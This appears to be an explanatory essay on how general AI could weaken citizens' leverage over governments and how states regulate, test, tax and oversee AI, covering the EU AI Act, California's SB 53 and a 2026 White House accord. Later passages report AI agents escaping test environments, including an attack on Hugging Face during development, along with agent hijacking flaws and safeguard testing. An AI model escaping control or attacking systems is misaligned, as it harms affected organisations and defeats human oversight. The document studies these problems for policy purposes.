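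This dependence has often pushed rulers towards policies that help people. A government that wants an educated workforce builds schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think that such investments also helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies about two generations later.

Drago and Laine (2025) make a similar argument about investment in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that powerful institutions look after ordinary people because people bring in money or can threaten the institutions' hold on power. If machines did the work, a school would no longer pay for itself through future taxes. Parents might still want human teachers, but the government would have less reason to fund them.

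Citizens could lose influence over a government that depended less on their taxes and work. Suppose a government raises £100 billion a year, £70 billion of it from taxes on people's wages and spending. A general strike that halved wages and spending for a year would cost the government £35 billion, so it would probably negotiate. Now suppose AI companies pay £90 billion of the same total and the public pays £10 billion. The same strike would cost the government £5 billion, and it would cause little disruption if machines ran the power stations and hospitals.

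The government could share the companies' money with everyone, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would reverse the dependence, because the state would control its citizens' income instead of needing their money. A family living on a monthly government payment might hesitate to join a protest against the government.

A narrow system would not have this effect. If a driving system replaced bus drivers who paid 1% of all taxes, the government would lose at most that 1%, and would recover some of the loss as the drivers found other work. The driving system could not collect taxes or guard a palace. As with wages, enough narrow systems together could have the same effect as general AI, but building them all would probably take much longer.

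Earlier technologies also changed whom rulers needed. Drago and Laine describe research by McInnes and colleagues on ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons, and that elite held power. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large infantries, and power spread more widely. This fits the argument that rulers share power with the people who fight for them, but it is suggestive at best, because much else changed over those centuries.

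### Evidence from oil-rich states

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already get much of their money from sources other than their citizens' work. According to Drago and Laine, oil provides about 75% of the Saudi government's revenue and about 30% of Norway's. If the dependence argument is right, such governments should on average be less democratic.

Many researchers have found that countries with large oil exports tend to be less democratic than others. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross reported that this was true even after he allowed for differences in income. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that countries that were already fairly democratic did not.

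Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the link in 2011. They argued that comparing countries with each other is misleading, because the ones with oil may have had weak institutions for other reasons. They instead followed each country over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found that rising oil income did not generally make countries less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and kept more of the profits. If they are right, government control of oil wealth does more harm than the wealth itself.

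Income from natural resources doesn't determine how a government treats its people either. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which leads rulers to spend on welfare.

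Oman's example is encouraging about poverty but not about freedom, because its people received hospitals and schools without gaining the power to remove the sultan. Drago and Laine also doubt that the threat of revolt would put pressure on a government with general AI, which could detect most plots early and use autonomous weapons against the rest.

Norway did better on both counts. It had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine accept this as proof that good institutions can resist the incentives, but they think few countries could copy it. Their worst example of the curse, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, is less convincing. It has mineral deposits worth an estimated $24 trillion and is one of the world's poorest countries, but most of those minerals are still in the ground,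 and long wars explain much of the poverty.

The comparison between oil and AI fails in several places, and the differences don't all point the same way:

| | Oil | General AI | Would citizens have more or less power than in an oil state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State's need for people | Still needs soldiers, police and officials | Might need far fewer of them | Less |
| Other work | People can still do other useful jobs | Machines might do those jobs too | Less |
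| Supply | Runs out, so rulers have a reason to develop other industries | Could keep improving | Less |
| Ownership | Usually the state | So far mostly private companies | Unclear |
| Where the money arrives first | Often countries with weak institutions | Includes some long-standing democracies | More |

The row on ownership matters most to the state's strength. A government that owns an oil field can spend the profits as it likes. One that relies on taxing a few AI companies may have to give them what they want, particularly if the companies can move abroad. A country without any such companies may get no AI revenue to replace its lost income taxes. General AI could hurt these governments' finances in the same way as losing their main industry.

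Drago and Laine suggest tracking where governments get their revenue to tell whether the curse is taking hold. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If that share rose towards the levels of oil states while income taxes shrank, governments would be starting to depend on companies instead of people's work.

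### Votes and courts

One reply to the dependence argument is that citizens would still have the vote. Democracies spend heavily on pensions for people who no longer work or serve in the army, partly because pensioners vote in large numbers. So a government can have a strong reason to look after people who bring it no money. Defenders of the argument can answer that pensioners live among working relatives who also vote, and that no democracy has yet had to keep its promises when hardly anyone worked.

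Courts can also restrain an automated state, as Australia's Robodebt scheme showed. From 2015 the government used software to find people who had supposedly claimed too much in benefits. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,600 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The software assumed an income of A$1,300 in every fortnight, so an honest claim looked like fraud. In 2019 the government conceded in a federal court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. By then the government had demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

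The courts did correct the error, but only after four years. The error was easy to explain to a judge because the software used the same simple sum for everyone. A general system might give each person a different, plausible reason for its decision, which would be much harder to challenge.

Kulveit and colleagues expect votes and courts to survive but matter less. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. A court's ruling also has force only if officials obey it. If the police were machines that followed only the government's orders, a judge would have no one to enforce a ruling against the government.

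Norway's institutions protected it because they were in place before the oil. Voters today still have jobs, pay most taxes and staff the army, so they could demand safeguards now, while the government still needs them. The dependence argument therefore supports acting early more than it supports the conclusion that elections are useless.

### Citizens with the same tools

General AI would also help people deal with the state. Someone who lost a benefit could have an AI system read the rules, find the mistake and write an appeal in minutes, at almost no cost. Today many people give up because they can't afford a lawyer. Bullock and colleagues expect people to use AI to protect their privacy, which could lead to a contest between citizens and governments over how much governments can see.

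Citizens and the state would not be equally powerful even if they had the same AI system. A citizen could use it to point out that a decision breaks the law, but not to search the government's database or release anyone from prison. The state can also afford to run many more copies of the system, and the company that makes it may decide who gets the best version.

Widespread use of such tools could also overload the state. Suppose a tribunal receives 10,000 appeals a year, the most it can hear, and AI raises that number to 50,000. Each year would then add 40,000 unheard cases, or four years' work. The government could hire more judges, make appeals harder to file or let machines decide them. The last option would probably be the cheapest, so a tool that made individuals stronger could lead the state to automate more of its decisions.

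### Officials who cannot check the machine

The arguments so far assume that leaders control the systems their governments use. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that control could gradually pass to whatever prepares the decisions, even if a person still signs them. Niu compares this to imperial China, where emperors had the final word but could not read every report. Tang emperors let palace eunuchs carry urgent military messages because the civil service was too slow. The eunuchs came to decide which reports reached the emperor first, and so which problems he treated as urgent.

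A modern minister could be in a similar position. Suppose 10,000 people respond to a consultation on a housing law. Reading each response for three minutes would take 500 hours, so the minister asks an AI system for a summary and three options. The minister chooses freely among them, but may never learn that many people proposed a fourth. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the system may leave out ideas that don't fit its categories.

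Niu also looked for signs of this problem in records of AI failures from 2016 to 2024. Countries with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. These governments may hide mistakes or deal with them quietly, or they may make fewer. Niu presents the result as a check on whether the idea is plausible, not as a measure of safety.

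Dependence on outside suppliers makes AI systems harder for a government to check. Engin, Gordon and colleagues point out in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) that a regulator can order a company to be transparent and still be unable to tell whether it has complied. A government may also rely on another country's data centres to run its services, which would leave it with legal authority over a system it could neither inspect nor replace.

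A state that can't check its own AI systems is weaker in one sense, but its citizens may not notice. An agency that can't explain why its model rejected a claim can still refuse to pay it. Engin and colleagues call power without legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency" and legitimacy without power "institutional impotence". This agency would have some of both, because it has power over the claimant but little control over the model.

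Officials can reduce the problem without reading everything. In the housing example, the minister's staff could read 100 responses chosen at random, which would take five hours. If 5% of all the responses raised a concern that the summary left out, the chance that none of the 100 mentioned it would be:

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.6\%$$

The staff would almost certainly find the omission, because any official can understand a letter about housing. This kind of check would not work for a defence plan or an economic forecast that no one in the government could judge, and those are the tasks where a government would most want a system more capable than its own staff.

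## What new tasks could general AI give to governments?

Governments already regulate, test, buy and tax narrow AI, and they can usually plan around what a system is for. An agency that approves driving software knows to ask about junctions and pedestrians. With general AI, officials would have to write rules and run tests without a list of the system's uses, and they might have to replace the revenue from taxes on work that machines had taken over. By December 2026 the European Union had binding rules for general models and California had lighter ones. Government testing before release and the main US safety agreement with AI companies still relied mostly on developers' consent.

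### Making rules without a list of uses

Rules for particular uses are easier to apply to narrow AI than to general AI. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, though licensed therapists can still use AI for tasks such as scheduling. Officials can easily apply the ban to an app that only offers therapy. Applying it to a general chatbot is harder, because someone may ask for a soup recipe and then for help with grief. The chatbot's developer never advertised therapy, and the same reply could count as treatment or as friendly advice.

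The EU's AI Act has rules for risky uses, such as hiring, and also regulates general models directly. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently do "a wide range of distinct tasks". A model can meet this definition while falling far short of AGI. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model probably qualifies if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ calculations. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify, however many calculations its training took.

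The strictest duties apply to models that could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Engineers can estimate the number for a language model with a simple formula:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the threshold. Training it on twice as much text takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, so its developer would have to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

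Computing power is easy to measure but can be a poor guide to ability. For example, a different harness greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC's games without extra training. The Commission can change the threshold, and can also apply the strict duties to a smaller model because of its abilities or number of users.

Aguilera Briones points out that whoever sets the definition of AGI can trigger or delay regulation. He wants governments to be able to challenge and revise definitions that come from elsewhere, which he calls "definitional sovereignty". The EU has some of this ability because its law doesn't mention AGI and officials set the threshold, so a company can't escape its duties by denying that it has built AGI.

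California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also covers models designed for many tasks, but only those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The largest developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, though the law largely lets them decide what the plan contains. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law may not last, because Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy.

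### Does the EU's law reach the laboratory?

The European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

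The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Legal experts therefore doubt that it covers the Hugging Face attack, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* disagrees, saying the Act begins to apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

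The Commission can also point to a requirement, reported in KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, that developers of the riskiest models assess the risks of developing them as well as of selling them. But a court might decide that this duty begins only when a model goes on sale.

A research exemption makes sense for most narrow systems. A program that predicts sepsis, for example, can't hurt a patient until a hospital uses it. But a general agent that can hack may do serious damage while it is still being tested.

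The AI Office has also struggled to find out what happened. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirms that the companies reported incidents, but says her staff lacked an overall picture and learnt of some cases from the press. She adds that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. In November the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe.

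Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. The Act binds developers, but the Commission has not yet shown that it can use the Act against accidents during development.

### Testing before release

Nobody can test every use of a general system, so government testers look for a few abilities that could cause great harm. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both examine models before release. In 2024, under earlier names, they jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured its skill at biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get past its safeguards.

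Such tests can lead to quick repairs. OpenAI reported in 2025 that the US center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with a known way of hijacking agents could have taken control of the computers the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Neither institute has a general legal right to examine a model before release, so both depend on agreements with developers. In June 2026, Trump ordered a scheme for examining leading models before release, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, but the Act doesn't require developers to get the Office's approval before release. Governments may have other powers they can use in an emergency. The US Commerce Department used such a power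 to suspend Claude Fable 5, but only after the model had been released.

A right of access would help, but tests can still miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 conversations. The chance that 1,000 test conversations all look safe is:

$$0.9999^{1000} \approx 90\%$$

If the public then had 10 million conversations a day with the model, it would do the dangerous thing about 1,000 times a day. Testers are more likely to find such behavior if they choose difficult requests instead of random ones, but they have to guess which ones are difficult. Governments therefore also need to know what happens after release. Virkkunen notes that the AI Act requires developers to monitor their models on the market and to have outside experts test the most capable ones.

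Release is also too late a deadline for testing models that companies use internally. A government tester who waited for release would have been too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack.

### Owning general AI, or buying it

A state that owned a general system would not need a developer's permission to inspect it. Switzerland has tried public development on a small scale. In 2025 two of its public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model with up to 70 billion parameters. Swiss companies can run it without depending on a foreign supplier, though it was well behind the leading commercial models from the start.

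Other governments provide computing power. Britain's £225 million Isambard-AI supercomputer opened in 2025 and serves researchers. In California, SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster. These projects let universities study AI, but they are far too small to compete with the largest developers, such as Anthropic, whose deals for computing power total $500 billion, more than a thousand times the cost of Isambard-AI.

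A government could also buy shares in a developer. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, for $8.9 billion. Owning part of an AI developer would give the public some of the profits, but it would also give the government a reason to regulate the company gently. If a government owned 10% of a developer worth $1 trillion, a new safety rule that reduced the company's value by 5% would cost the government $5 billion.

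In November 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched a year later, is much more limited. It connects the computers and data of national laboratories to speed up scientific research. The international consortium that Forethought designed is only a plan. Public ownership on that scale would make it more likely that the state becomes too powerful.

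Governments have made the most progress as customers of general AI. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered a new version of the website America.gov, where an AI chatbot will help people find federal services. One general system can answer questions about passports, taxes and benefits, a task that would once have needed several narrow systems. But if many agencies rely on the same system, they will face the same hold-up problem as private firms.

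Public bodies also find it hard to adopt AI. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, gave some reasons in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. Freedom of information laws may let the public request an official's conversations with a chatbot, so young staff use their personal accounts instead. An agency that has cut staff may have salary money left over, but it can't spend it on AI, which comes out of the IT budget.

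Ball found models useful for listing every legal power the government had on an issue. He warns against asking a model to write a whole statute, because the result will contain serious mistakes. A government therefore gains little new ability from buying general AI unless it also changes its budgets and rules and keeps staff who can check the output.

### Taxing an economy with less paid work

Most governments depend heavily on taxes on work. In the average OECD country, personal income tax and social security contributions provide about half of all tax revenue, although some of the income tax comes from investments. In the US, personal income and payroll taxes made up about 84% of federal revenue in 2024, while taxes on company profits made up 11%.

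A country can therefore lose revenue without becoming poorer. Suppose its national income is £1,000 billion, and it taxes wages at 35% and income from capital, such as profits and rents, at 15% (invented numbers). General AI then reduces the share of income that goes to workers from 60% to 40%:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | £600 billion | £400 billion |
| Income from capital | £400 billion | £600 billion |
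| Tax on wages | £210 billion | £140 billion |
| Tax on income from capital | £60 billion | £90 billion |
| **Total revenue** | **£270 billion** | **£230 billion** |

The loss is the fall in the labour share multiplied by the gap between the two tax rates:

$$\Delta R = Y \times \Delta s \times (t_L - t_K) = 1{,}000 \times (-0.2) \times (0.35 - 0.15) = -40$$

Y is national income, *s* is the labour share, and the *t*s are the tax rates on labour and capital. The government could recover the £40 billion by raising the tax on capital income from 15% to about 22%. An economy 17% larger would also produce the old revenue at the old rates.

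Supporting the people who lost income would be much more expensive. If the government replaced half of the £200 billion in lost wages, it would need another £100 billion a year. Without growth, the tax on capital income would have to rise to about 38%, which might discourage the investment that the economy now relied on.

Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood examined the alternatives in a 2025 paper on public finance. In the first of the two stages they describe, machines take over work, but people still do most of the economy's spending, using income from shares, savings and public payments. A tax on spending, such as VAT, could then become the main source of revenue. Owners would pay it on the profits they spend but not on those they invest. Because the tax takes a larger share of a poor family's income than a rich family's, the government might need to return some of the money as payments.

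In the second stage, AGI systems produce most of the economy's value and use a growing share of its resources, for example by building more data centres. People's spending may then be too small a part of the economy for taxes on it to pay for the government. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing the AGI systems themselves to harvesting a natural resource, such as a forest, because a heavy tax now leaves less to grow and be taxed later.

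Suppose the systems are worth £100 billion and grow by 20% a year. A government that took all of that growth would collect £20 billion every year. If it took nothing for five years, the systems would grow to about £249 billion, and it could then take £50 billion a year. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that the best tax rate depends on how much people value income now compared with later. A family that has just lost its wages may not be able to wait five years.

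If only one country taxed AGI, the companies might also move abroad. An international agreement would prevent this but is hard to maintain. More than 130 countries and territories backed a minimum tax of 15% on large multinational companies in 2021, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt groups with US parent companies from its main rules. Those groups include most of the leading AI developers.

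A public wealth fund would give citizens a share of the profits through ownership. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue in such a fund since the 1970s and pays residents a yearly dividend. In 2021 Sam Altman proposed that large American companies pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their market value in shares, for distribution to all adults. If a fund kept the shares instead, its part of each company after ten years would be:

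$$1 - 0.975^{10} \approx 22\%$$

The fund would profit automatically if AI companies came to dominate the economy. But it would lose money if AI shares were overpriced, and it would leave politicians in charge of a huge sum. These ideas are still proposals. Workplace data shows only limited job displacement so far, so governments have time to prepare them but are under little pressure to do so.

### A voluntary accord with the companies

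Governments that don't want to legislate on AI can negotiate commitments with the companies instead. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred term for AI. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board oversees both the internal and the external reports.

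This structure suits general AI because it doesn't depend on predicting every use. Auditors can ask whether a company would notice a model breaking into other computers, whatever task the model was doing. But the accord doesn't specify what auditors must test, and it has no penalties or supervising agency. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

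The promises became more specific on 3 December, when officials met the companies again. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. These dates will at least let outsiders see which companies have kept the agreement.

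Existing law could give the accord some force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that advertised an audit and never held one might be breaking the law. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC is already investigating several AI companies and is likely to demand documents and testimony from executives. The administration's new task force on AI is also considering how to use existing liability laws. Those laws mostly apply after someone has been harmed, which is too late to prevent a disaster.

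### Talking to China

Agents can cross borders in seconds, so a government may need to warn a rival about a system it has lost control of. The US and China agreed in September to set up a way of doing this, and have since announced more ambitious aims with very little detail:

| Date (2026) | What they agreed | Where this appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 25–26 September | To hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents | Written statements from both governments |
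| 19 November | To cooperate more on AI | China's account of the Shenzhen summit |
| 20 November | To create "joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks to reporters |
| Late November | That people should always take part in military decisions | A television interview with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two September statements, which match closely. The later promises are less certain. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that Trump did not describe the guardrails or give a date for negotiating them. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the military understanding.

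That understanding is broader than the one Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. The two governments would have to decide which military actions it covers and how much a person has to do. An officer who approves 200 targets an hour takes part in every decision but has only 18 seconds for each. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

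The incident channel is more practical. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each country would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, both would have to agree on which ones to pass on, and technical staff would have to run the channel. The accord doesn't require American companies to report anything, and under California's law reports go to the state government. The US might therefore lack reliable reports to send to Beijing through the channel.

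Bessent also expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Rivals can share these methods without sharing the models, though a detailed test for a dangerous ability may also show how to improve that ability. Competition limits other forms of cooperation. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the US tightened its chip controls days before the Shenzhen summit. The two leaders are expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

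### Acting early or waiting

Ball thinks governments should wait until the form of the technology is clearer before taking large steps, even though he puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%. He worries that early rules are hard to undo, so a government that guesses wrong could help cause what it fears. For example, strict rules against runaway AI might make open models illegal and leave a few companies with enormous power.

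Ball sees little point in extending old institutions to control general AI, because it could change what governments themselves can do. Technical uncertainty also supports his view. He asks whether future systems will learn after release by reading ever longer inputs or by changing their own parameters. A law that required approval of one fixed set of parameters would fit only the first kind of system.

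He also expects industries to use AI laws to protect jobs, citing bans on AI mental health services. Supporters of the Illinois law can answer that it protects patients from untested treatment, though it could also protect jobs.

Ball supports government action against well-understood threats, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and he thinks transparency and whistleblower protection would be useful in almost any future. He opposed SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but supported the less strict SB 53 a year later, partly because new reasoning models had impressed him.

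Ball would apply broader rules to companies instead of models. One test for which companies to cover would be their spending on research and development, which they record carefully because it is tax-deductible. Officials would supervise these companies' practices continuously, as they do with banks, instead of approving each product. This suits general systems that change every few weeks, but it would miss a small group that removed the safeguards from a powerful open model.

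One argument for acting early is that governments work slowly. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules for general models until August 2026. At the same pace, a government that began work in December 2026 would have enforceable rules in the spring of 2032. By then, if machines have taken over much of people's work, voters and workers may also have less influence over governments and companies.

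But the Act's history also supports Ball. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which soon became the most important kind of AI. Legislators added such rules only after negotiations had begun, though starting early did give them a text to amend. David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, when he argued that a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what it will do and becomes harder to control as its effects become obvious.

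Governments can reduce this problem by choosing measures that are easy to reverse. They can repeal a reporting rule in a year, whereas a national AGI project would create a large organisation with strong reasons to resist closure. A tax law could, for example, introduce a payment to every adult only if the labour share falls below 45%. Legislators would then agree on the payment while most people still had wages, and the law would cost little if the share never fell that far.

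When Ball gave his interview, ten months before the attack on Hugging Face, such an attack was mostly a scenario in research papers. Governments now have a detailed record of one, so a duty to secure test environments and report escapes would address a threat that meets Ball's standard of being well defined.
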